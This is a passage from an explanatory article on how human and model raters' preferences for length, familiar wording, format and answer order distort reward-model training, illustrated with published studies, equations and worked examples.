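*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner test by changing length and content separately, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones. GPT-4 apparently favored the information that longer answers usually contain.

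This result may not hold for human raters, because GPT-4 processes the whole text, while a hurried rater may skim a long answer and miss the repetition. Bharadwaj and colleagues used similar controlled edits to test reward models.

### When raters prefer the shorter answer

Extra words help less when a question needs only a short answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. One answer discusses context and nuance for more than 500 words, while another makes a similar point far more briefly. GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the short one. This shows that people can penalise length where GPT-4 rewards it, though a single example can't show how common this is.

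Extra words can also make a solution harder to follow. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reports a test on mathematics and other questions with definite answers. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions under instructions close to those OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters. It strongly preferred shorter solutions to longer ones whose extra length came largely from false starts and changes of plan. Human raters given the same instructions might well agree, but the test did not include any.

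Chen and colleagues found that in PRISM, too, the effect of length varied with the prompt. It was larger when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, where an answer has more to cover. On controversial topics, an extra standard deviation of length added 1.68 points more than it did on other topics.

People also differ in the length they want. Chen and colleagues searched the comments that PRISM participants could write in their own words after each conversation. They found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the search caught only about a fifth of such requests.

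These requests predicted ratings in other conversations. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The difference was limited, since someone who asked for brevity in a fifth of their other conversations would give length about 1.2 points less weight than someone who made no requests, and the average weight was 5.56. On this estimate, most people who ask for shorter answers still rate longer ones higher.

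Preferences may also differ by region. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 PRISM pairs in which people born in one region had chosen answers from the model Mistral-7b. The rules that best explained those choices favoured concise answers, while the rules for people from another region who had rejected Llama-2-7b more often favoured detail. This is weak evidence about regional taste. The researchers selected the 30 pairs because Mistral-7b had won them, so the rules may describe how that model writes rather than what people in the region generally want.

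A much larger test is possible in French. The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better conversation. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The government publishes the votes and conversations, so researchers can fit LMSYS's style equation to them and see whether French speakers reward length as strongly.

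They would have to allow for compar:IA's unusual practice of showing, after each vote, an estimate of the energy each answer used. The estimate depends partly on the number of tokens, so regular visitors could learn to associate long answers with waste, which might weaken a preference for length. The site is also popular in schools and universities, so its visitors do not represent French speakers in general.

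### Working conditions and shortcuts

If the theory of rational inattention is right, time limits and pay per comparison should both make raters rely more on their defaults. A rater who receives $0.50 per comparison earns $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $30 by spending one. Unless someone checks the labels, the rater has a financial reason to pick the longer answer without reading both closely.

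This is a prediction, and pay cannot fully explain the preference for longer answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are unpaid and can take as long as they like, yet they also favour longer answers. But they have little to lose from a careless vote, so under the theory they would rely on defaults too.

Direct evidence that annotators take shortcuts comes from a related task. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 online workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225 questions. They recorded working time and keystrokes and looked for signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage or entering the correct answer as the first option. Forty-nine of the workers also took cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting but wrong answer. Low scores correlated moderately with the signs of low effort,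 which suggests that these signs reflect a habit of taking shortcuts.

The shortcuts affected the data. Models that saw too little of the material to work out the answer properly did better on questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts. Models trained on those questions also generalized less well to questions from other people. Raters choose between answers rather than write questions, but picking the longer answer without reading closely would be a comparable shortcut, and a reward model could learn it in the same way. Malaviya and colleagues found no simple predictor of when workers would take shortcuts. For example, harder passages did not reliably lead to more of them.

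A rater's choices can also change from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. With so few comparisons, that figure could easily be off by several points, and we can't tell from it why people changed their minds. Many of the answers may have been close in quality. But if tiredness or mood plays a part, conditions that affect a whole workforce could push many labels in the same direction.

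Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially on prompts about distress or loneliness, and that this preference grows as raters see more disturbing material. This is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it is unclear how often people who compare model answers work under similar conditions.

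Their proposal concerns emotional tone, but the same kind of test would work for length. A company that records who made each comparison and when could check whether its raters choose the longer answer more often towards the end of a shift. It would have to compare similar prompts and answers from the same models, because a change in the prompts or answers could produce the same pattern as a change in the raters. Randomly assigning prompts to different times of day would mostly solve this problem.

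## Do raters prefer familiar text?

Two answers of the same length and layout can differ in how ordinary their wording is. For example, one poem about autumn might describe falling leaves and golden light, while another compares the season to a dentist's waiting room. Raters have a typicality bias if they tend to choose the more ordinary of two equally correct answers. Training a language model on their labels could then make its answers more conventional.

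### What psychologists have found

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) proposed that people come to like a thing just by encountering it often. Zajonc first gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "on" and "off", and asked which word had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word they chose was also the more common one in print. That might only mean that people write more about good things, so Zajonc next tested words that nobody knew. Seventy-two people read made-up "Turkish" words aloud, some words once and others up to 25 times, and then guessed whether each meant something good or bad. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them more often. Chinese-like characters, which people looked at but did not read aloud, gave the same result in all but one case.

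Liking rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few mattered most. Ten more encounters with a word that someone has read a thousand times should change almost nothing, and Zajonc used this to explain why another team didn't find the effect with ordinary English words. Mere exposure therefore predicts that raters will prefer answers without rare terms and odd phrases, but will have little preference between one common word and another. The preference would also depend on what raters have been reading, so people who compare chatbot answers all day might come to like the way chatbots write.

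A related idea is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, argued that people enjoy something more when it is easier to process, and that repetition is one thing that makes processing easier. Zajonc (2001), however, had argued that fluency cannot explain the effect of exposure.

Fluency affects whether people judge a text to be true, as well as how much they like it. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews experiments on such effects. In one, people judged rhymed sayings to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. In another, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill. A rater comparing two answers might likewise give the one that is easier to read a higher score for accuracy.

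The effect depends on what people are trying to do. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) describes experiments in which people liked androgynous faces when they only had to detect a face, but disliked them when they had to sort them into male and female. Yoo and colleagues add that people sometimes value difficulty, as with a puzzling painting. Raters looking for an original poem might therefore favour a less predictable one, even if they prefer conventional wording in a summary.

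Raters may also check familiar claims less carefully. According to schema congruity theory, people accept information that fits their existing beliefs with less critical thought. In Xing's equation, this uncritical acceptance would lower the attention multiplier, β, whereas exposure and fluency would add to the default, η, in favour of the familiar answer. Raters who share a popular misconception have little reason to check an answer that repeats it, and they may miss that the other answer is right.

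### A test on equally correct answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turned these ideas into an equation for the reward:

reward = true value + α × ln( probability of the answer under a base model )

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, gives a higher probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, can therefore be used to measure how typical a text is. If α, the weight on log-likelihood in the reward, is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

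To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They computed the difference in average log-likelihood per token for each pair, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness score.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With Llama, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher score, or a 59% chance of winning. This is similar to the effect LMSYS found for a unit of length. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness, α fell to 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

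They also found that, in samples of 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one under five smaller base models in about 54% to 62% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so the preferred answers may have been both more likely and more accurate. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather than people.

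### What else likelihood may measure

Two answers with the same correctness score can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. A base model gives a garbled sentence low probability, and raters have good reason to mark it down, so some of the estimated α could reflect good judgement. The estimate could also be too low. If fluency makes text seem more accurate, raters may already have given familiar answers higher correctness scores, and matching pairs on those scores would hide part of the bias.

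Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, show how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. They tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Asking a model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Making the model choose unlikely words more often did, but it also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a map showed a river, and in the next line the river had not existed for centuries.

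The two researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. Eight pairs are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers picked some of them for their extreme differences. But someone who saw only the choices and the likelihoods could easily have misread a preference for coherent stories as typicality bias.

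Length is another possible confound. The opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, and in a short text they make up more of the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the one-word story "Silence", scored alone, had an average surprise (negative log-likelihood) of 6.2 per token, about three times the figure for typical stories. Scoring an answer together with its prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but their equation had no term for length. If longer answers also had higher average likelihood, α would include some of the raters' preference for length.

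Likelihood also combines wording with format, because a base model assigns probabilities to list markers and headings as well as to words. Psychologists can separate the two, as they did in the font experiment by keeping the instructions the same. The fluency review also describes a study in which people thought familiar forms of currency would buy more than unfamiliar ones.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so they may have had no preference at all. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 points more often than the people did. Even a clear human preference wouldn't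 show whether readers like markdown because they are used to it or because it helps them find things.

### From a slight preference to mode collapse

A small typicality bias can have a large effect once a policy trains against it. With penalty λ, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward/λ)

Suppose the starting model is the base model, and write π for the probability it gives an answer. Substituting Zhang and colleagues' reward gives:

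π × e^(true value/λ) × e^(α ln π / λ) = π^(1 + α/λ) × e^(true value/λ)

The last factor on the left is π raised to the power α/λ, and multiplying it by the first π gives π raised to the power 1 + α/λ. Equally good answers have the same factor for true value, so it cancels. Among those answers, training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to this power and rescales them to add up to one.

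Two equally good answers might have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α equals λ, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become proportional to 0.36 and 0.16, so the first answer's share rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%.

| α/λ | Exponent | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 9 | 10 | 98% | 2% |

Without the bias, the policy would keep the base model's 60–40 split. The bias increases the typical answer's share, and the increase is larger when the bias is stronger or the penalty is weaker. A modest difference in quality can offset this. With α at 0.57 and λ at 0.1, the two answers become equally likely if the second answer's true value is higher by 0.67 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.27. Given that difference, raters without typicality bias would choose the second answer 57% of the time. The bias therefore matters most where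 many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

Researchers call it mode collapse when a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would do. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, and each time it wrote that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 20 models whose stories kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average.

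The formula shows that typicality bias can cause mode collapse, but the HelpSteer estimates don't show how much. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The average is the total divided by the number of tokens, n, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(nλ). With α at 0.57 and λ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers, and the 60–40 split becomes 94–6. For two 20-token answers, the split becomes 63–37, and for two 200-token answers it barely changes from 60–40. Long answers may still differ enough in average likelihood for the bias to affect which answers the policy gives, but using 0.57 directly in the formula greatly overstates the sharpening.

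The derivation also assumes that the policy starts from the base model, but imitation training usually comes first and may leave less variety to lose.

### Other causes of the narrowing

Training a model to imitate sample answers can reduce variety before any comparison labels are used. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found less diverse answers from models that fitted their sample answers more closely, and from models trained on more samples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced a recurring pattern, stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data.

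Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training and measured how predictable each stage's stories were to the other family's base model. After imitation training, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token than those of its base model. After direct preference optimisation on comparison labels, the figure was 24.0%. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, nearly all the increase in predictability came before training on comparison labels. The preference stage still had some effect, because the stories were more predictable to each family's own trained model after it than before.

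How much each training stage reduces the variety of a model's answers seems to depend on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that preference training removes unusual answers when variety remains after imitation, but removes little when imitation has already made the answers similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, answers can be more varied than the target, so collapse is not inevitable.

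Zhang and colleagues also recovered some of the lost variety by asking models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. This made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The models could evidently still produce less typical answers, whatever had made them rare.

### Do model judges share the preference?

Language models now produce many comparison labels, so their preference for familiar text matters too. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training strengthens it. They showed each OLMo-2 and Zephyr model 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, with each pair in both orders, and recorded the probability the model gave to each story being better. They estimated how that probability changed with the story's predictability, holding length constant.

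Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. No trained model's estimated preference grew by as much as one percentage point on an average pair. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it could have missed growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The two stories in a pair also came from different training stages, so the estimates may combine a preference for predictable writing with a preference for stories from a particular stage.

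This is only weak evidence about human labels, because direct preference optimisation can change what a model writes without changing how it answers a question about which story is better. The wording of the question made a much larger difference. After imitation training, the Zephyr model chose an intact story over the same words in random order in 88% of tests when asked which text was "better", but chose the scrambled words in 87% when asked which was "more creative".

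Several studies of trained models find a preference for familiar text. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) reports that models checking mathematics were more likely to call a solution wrong when they assigned its wording a low probability. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found that on questions about idioms and well-known facts, model judges favoured answers containing familiar information over answers that followed the instruction more exactly.

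Some of a reward model's preference for familiar text may come from the language model it is built on rather than from the raters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the analysis separated the reward models by training data.

People's taste may be quite different from models'. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which human participants and five language models chose between texts by people and texts by models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. The analysis detected no extra preference among the models for their own writing. It did not measure how probable each description was under a base model, so it doesn't directly contradict the HelpSteer result. But it suggests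 that labels from model judges are a poor guide to how much people like familiar text.

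## How can a reward model that fits its labels rank a pair the wrong way round?

Xing proves that a reward model can match its raters' choices exactly and still score the worse answer higher. This can happen even when raters notice quality differences equally well in every pair, provided their default depends on each answer separately. Each answer then has a fixed bonus, b, for its format, length or familiar wording, and the default for a pair, η, is the difference between the two bonuses. The log odds of choosing A over B become:

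log odds = b(A) − b(B) + β × ( R*(A) − R*(B) )

Grouping the terms by answer gives:

log odds = ( βR*(A) + b(A) ) − ( βR*(B) + b(B) )

The Bradley–Terry model requires exactly this, one number per answer and log odds equal to the difference. The scores that fit the labels are therefore:

r = βR* + b

Adding the same constant to every score makes no difference, but no other scores fit. If A is the better answer, a reversal occurs when:

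b(B) − b(A) > β × ( R*(A) − R*(B) )

Suppose A has a deliberative value of 2, B has a value of 1, and β is 0.5. B's familiar format adds 0.8 to its score, and A's format adds nothing. A scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.3. The log odds of choosing A are −0.3, so raters choose A only 43% of the time, and a reward model that reproduces their choices ranks B first.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | Raters choosing A |
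|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 77% |

With β at 1, the same default no longer reverses the pair's ranking. The raters like B's format as much as before, but they notice enough of the difference in quality for it to outweigh the format.

Reversals are most likely when the answers are close in quality or the difference is hard to see. With β at 0.5, a format bonus of 0.8 outweighs any quality difference smaller than 1.6 units. In the earlier example about a medicine, mentioning the drug interaction added only 0.2 to the log odds. A length coefficient as large as LMSYS's, 0.249, would put the incomplete answer ahead if it were one unit longer.

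Raters' attention has to be equal only among answers to the same prompt, because they never compare answers to different prompts. They could examine coding answers closely and skim medical ones, and each prompt would still have a set of scores that fits its labels exactly.

### Why the usual checks miss it

In the example with β at 0.5, the reward model fits its labels as well as any model can. Raters split 43 to 57, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.68, and scores of 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B reach that minimum. A model with the correct R* and β but without the default would score A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. It would predict that 62% of raters choose A, and its loss would be 0.76, worse than the 0.69 for equal scores.

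Testing the models on new labels from the same raters does not help, because those labels contain the same default. Suppose that in every test pair one answer is better by one unit of quality and one answer has the familiar format, and that the better answer has the format in half of the pairs. When quality and format favour the same answer, the log odds are 0.5 for quality plus 0.8 for format, or 1.3, and 79% of raters choose that answer. When they conflict, the log odds favour the worse answer by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and 57% of raters choose it. The table shows how often each model predicts the rater's choice.

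| Test pairs | Reward model fitted to the labels | Model that ranks by R* |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar format on the better answer | 79% | 79% |
| Familiar format on the worse answer | 57% | 43% |
| All pairs | 68% | 61% |

No model could exceed 68% here, because the raters do not all make the same choice. The biased model has the higher held-out accuracy, so an engineer who selected on accuracy would choose it, even though it ranks half of the pairs wrongly and the other model ranks them all correctly. If the familiar format were on the better answer in 90% of pairs, the biased model would score 76% and the other 75%, and a small test set could not tell the models apart.

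Agreement between raters can be misleading too. Without a default, 62% of raters would choose A, and two raters would make the same choice 53% of the time. If B's format were worth 2.5, 88% would choose B, and two raters would agree 79% of the time. A project manager who measured quality by agreement would prefer the second set of labels.

Surface features alone can predict many real choices. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) correctly classified 63.5% of votes from the French site compar:IA using only formatting. Adding length and measures of language raised the figure only to 64.2%. Both figures are for the votes used in fitting, so accuracy on new votes might be lower. Differences between models also explain much of the pattern, and a model that formats its answers heavily may also write better answers.

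*Style over Substance* (2026) examined human preferences between descriptions of emotions. A rule based only on which system wrote each description scored 65.5 out of 100 on an accuracy measure, about the same as language models with 7 billion parameters that read the text. On pairs matched for length, the rule and the models were again within about a point of each other. Training a judge to ignore length and the writer's identity lowered its score. These results might mean that the raters favoured style, but some systems may write better descriptions, and the training may have removed signs of quality along with the style.

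A reward model can favour style even more strongly than its raters do. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large models trained to predict preferences, compared predictions with human labels on validation data of the same kind as the training data. Raters tended to prefer the answer with the more appealing style, and the predictions leaned further towards that answer. The study concludes that the model relied too much on style.

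Part of that gap could appear even in a model that fits its labels perfectly. In the test set above, raters choose the familiar format 79% of the time in one half of the pairs and 57% in the other, or 68% overall. The fitted reward model scores the familiar format higher in every pair. Counting only which response scores higher therefore turns a modest majority among raters into a uniform ranking.

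Imperfect training may cause more reversals. In *WorldPM*, the model quickly learned pairs that followed the majority's style preferences and spent most of its training learning the exceptions. If engineers stopped training early, the model might reverse pairs that it would rank correctly with a better fit to the same labels.

### Order effects and format effects

Raters may also favour whichever answer they see first, but engineers can change the order without changing either answer. Suppose A and B have the same format, and appearing first adds 0.8 to an answer's log odds of winning. With β at 0.5, A wins 43% of comparisons when it appears second, as it did against B's familiar format. When A appears first, its log odds are 1.3 and it wins 79%. If engineers randomise the order, A wins 61% overall and gets the higher score.

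Randomizing the positions of answers does not remove the format default, because an answer keeps its headings and familiar phrases wherever it appears. To balance format the same way, engineers would have to show each answer's content in both formats.

Randomising positions does weaken the evidence about quality. A's 61% corresponds to log odds of 0.43, compared with 0.5 for raters with no order effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived the size of this reduction. Let D be the share of judgments that go to the first of two equally good answers, minus the share that go to the second. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the log odds by about:

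1 − D²

In the example, D is 0.38 and the factor is 0.86. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. The factor falls because a strong preference for the first position moves the log odds far from zero, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so a difference in quality changes few choices.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on language models acting as judges. When one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, saw pairs in both orders, it chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments. For the 15 judges where the comparison was possible, the reduction on new prompts closely matched the prediction. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the analysis included position. Human raters may have weaker order effects, but the formula would apply to them too.

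If each answer in a pair is shown first equally often, an order effect cannot reverse the pair by itself, because averaging over both orders leaves the same answer ahead. But raters with stronger order effects give weaker evidence about quality. If they label some pairs and other raters label the rest, quality will affect the labels less in the pairs they handle, just as if they had examined those pairs less closely.

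### When raters notice some differences more than others

If β differs between pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits the labels. Xing gives a test for this. Take three answers and add the log odds around the loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. If scores explain the choices, the sum must be:

( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the scores cancel. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared answers, however long, then every chain of comparisons between two answers gives the same total. One can therefore set any answer's score to zero and find the others by adding log odds along a chain.

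Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) compare ranking to exchange rates in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. If a trader changes euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros, and always ends with the starting amount, a single price for each currency can match all the rates. If the trader ends with more or less, no set of prices can.

Xing's example has three answers with deliberative values of 2, 1 and 0, and no default. With one convenient choice of scale, the figures are:

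| Comparison | Difference in R* | β | Log odds | Raters choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

This could happen if B and C had nearly the same wording, so that C's mistake stood out beside B, while A was organised so differently that raters struggled to compare it with either. A majority chooses the better answer in every pair, but the sum around the loop is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5 rather than 0, so no scores can fit all three comparisons.

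Training produces scores anyway. When log odds are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and Xing shows that the fit is then approximately a least-squares projection. This means that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the observed log odds, measured by the sum of squared errors. Pairs with more labels count for more. If the three pairs have equal numbers of labels, C's score is zero, A's is x and B's is y, the fit minimises:

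(x − y − 0.1)² + (x − 0.1)² + (y − 0.5)²

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to x and y are both zero:

2x − y = 0.2

2y − x = 0.4

The first equation gives y = 2x − 0.2. Substituting this into the second gives 3x = 0.8, so A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.33. The reward model ranks B above A, although most raters preferred A to B and A to C.

The least-squares fit divides the loop sum of 0.5 equally among the three comparisons, subtracting 0.167 from each in the direction of the loop. This turns A's lead of 0.1 over B into a deficit of 0.067.

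The reversal does not depend on the approximation. Suppose the labels show the true shares, every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each answer any score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers exactly by their average win rate, a voting method called the Borda count. A wins 52.5% of comparisons with each rival. B wins 47.5% against A and 62.2% against C, an average of 54.9%. The fit therefore ranks B above A, even though A beats B, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does.

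The ranking also depends on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compared A with C, there would be no loop, and scores of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C would fit exactly. If raters also compare A with C, A's score falls below B's once those comparisons are more than a third as common as comparisons of each other pair, even though A wins most of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of these near-copies in the pool can change the scores.

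### How uneven attention has to be

In the least-squares fit with equal numbers of labels, B overtakes A when:

log odds(B over C) > 2 × log odds(A over B) + log odds(A over C)

If the three answers are evenly spaced in quality and β is the same in both of A's comparisons, β has to be more than four times as large when raters compare B with C. That is a big difference, but a smaller one can be enough for raters to reverse the order of answers that are much closer in quality.

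Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of model within one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. If the relationship between B and C multiplies their log odds by 1.37, B overtakes A only when A's lead over B is less than about an eighth of B's lead over C. This helps explain why the researchers' correction hardly changed the leaderboard.

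Limited attention might not explain their result. Bakshi and colleagues argue that it predicts less decisive votes when models are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies were more decisive. However, similar wording could make the remaining differences easier to spot, which would raise β. In the newer of their two main datasets, votes were more decisive when answers had similar wording and less decisive when they differed a lot in length. The evidence from reward-model data is weaker. In OpenAI's summary comparisons, votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as other votes, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone.

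Attention can also vary between raters who judge the same pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the average-win-rate rule still holds when something outside the reward model's input affects the labels, such as the rater's identity or a lapse in reasoning. Suppose a fifth of raters look up the medicine and choose the complete answer, while the others prefer the neater, incomplete answer by 7 to 3. The complete answer loses with 44% of the labels (20% from the careful raters and 24% from the rest), and the reward model cannot give extra weight to the raters who checked.

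Engineers often merge several raters' choices into one label by majority vote. With enough raters, this would correct the ranking in the three-answer example. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model trained on majority labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. But when the true split is 52.5 to 47.5, small panels often choose the less popular answer. With three raters per pair, A's average win rate is 53.7% and B's is 57.1%, so B still ranks first. It would take about 70 raters per pair to put A ahead.

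Majority voting makes raters' bias toward a familiar format worse. In the first example, 57% of individual raters chose the worse answer because its format was familiar. A panel of three would choose it 61% of the time, and a very large panel would choose it almost every time.

### Looking for cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing tested whether votes from Chatbot Arena fit a single set of scores. The analysis measures the cyclic share, which is the fraction of the variation in log odds that no scores can explain. It fits scores by least squares, then divides the weighted sum of the squared errors by the weighted sum of the squared log odds. In the three-answer example, each error is 0.167, so the cyclic share is 0.083/0.27, or 31%.

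The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing removed the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Sampling noise creates some cycles even when a Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. To estimate how many, Xing fitted the model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and measured the cyclic share in each. The average was 2.5%, compared with 4.2% in the real votes. If the model were right, a share that large would arise only about 0.8% of the time (p = 0.008).

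The observed win rates differ only slightly from what a single set of scores would predict. Using the best scores in place of the win rates loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, and a yes-or-no vote can carry up to one bit.

The finding also depends on how the analysis handles ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model raised the p-value to 0.06, but this also brings all the log odds closer to zero, so it may hide real cycles. The finding held when Xing required at least 50 or at least 200 votes per pair instead of 100.

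Xing also compared kinds of prompt. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, against an expected 4.5%, and 4.1% for creative prompts, against an expected 2.9%. Mathematics prompts showed no excess. The coding excess fits an explanation based on attention, because coding answers take effort to check, but mathematical answers are often hard to check too. Each group had few votes, and even the coding result could easily be chance (p = 0.088).

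Cycles can also appear when raters pay equal attention to everything, because the dataset pools many prompts and visitors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had collected conversations from 90,051 users in 149 languages. Suppose half of the prompts are about coding, where three models have scores of 3, 1.5 and 0, and on the other half the models are equally good. The scores fit the votes exactly within each half. In the combined votes, the first model beats the second 66% of the time, the second beats the third 66%, and the first beats the third 73%. The log odds are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.98, so the sum around the loop is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.98 = 0.34.

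The pairs of models are not a random sample either, because the site chooses which models to compare and Xing kept only those with enough votes. The test therefore gives reasonable evidence that one score per model cannot fully describe the votes, but it does not show that uneven attention is the reason. Bakshi and colleagues gave each pair of models its own multiplier, learned from the votes. This barely improved predictions of new votes and made them worse for pairs missing from the training data.

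This test cannot detect a default that depends on each answer alone, because the default's bonuses cancel around every loop, just as the scores do. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the unexplained remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking, but a small remainder shows only that one ranking summarises the choices well, not that the raters cared about quality.

Suppose visitors ignored content and chose answers in proportion to their length. A 400-word answer would beat a 200-word answer by 2 to 1, a 200-word answer would beat a 100-word answer by 2 to 1, and a 400-word answer would beat a 100-word answer by 4 to 1. These odds multiply exactly as the Bradley–Terry model requires, so the cyclic share would be zero even though the scores would measure only length.

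## Do trained reward models prefer the worse answer because of its style?

An experiment that changes an answer's style but not its content can reveal a preference for style, even when that preference attaches to each answer separately and so can't be found by looking for cycles in the labels. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models this way. In one of its examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score to 4.66. The clause changed the score by 0.19 and the error changed it by only 0.01, so the model ranked the wrong answer above the correct one.

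### Correct and wrong answers in three styles

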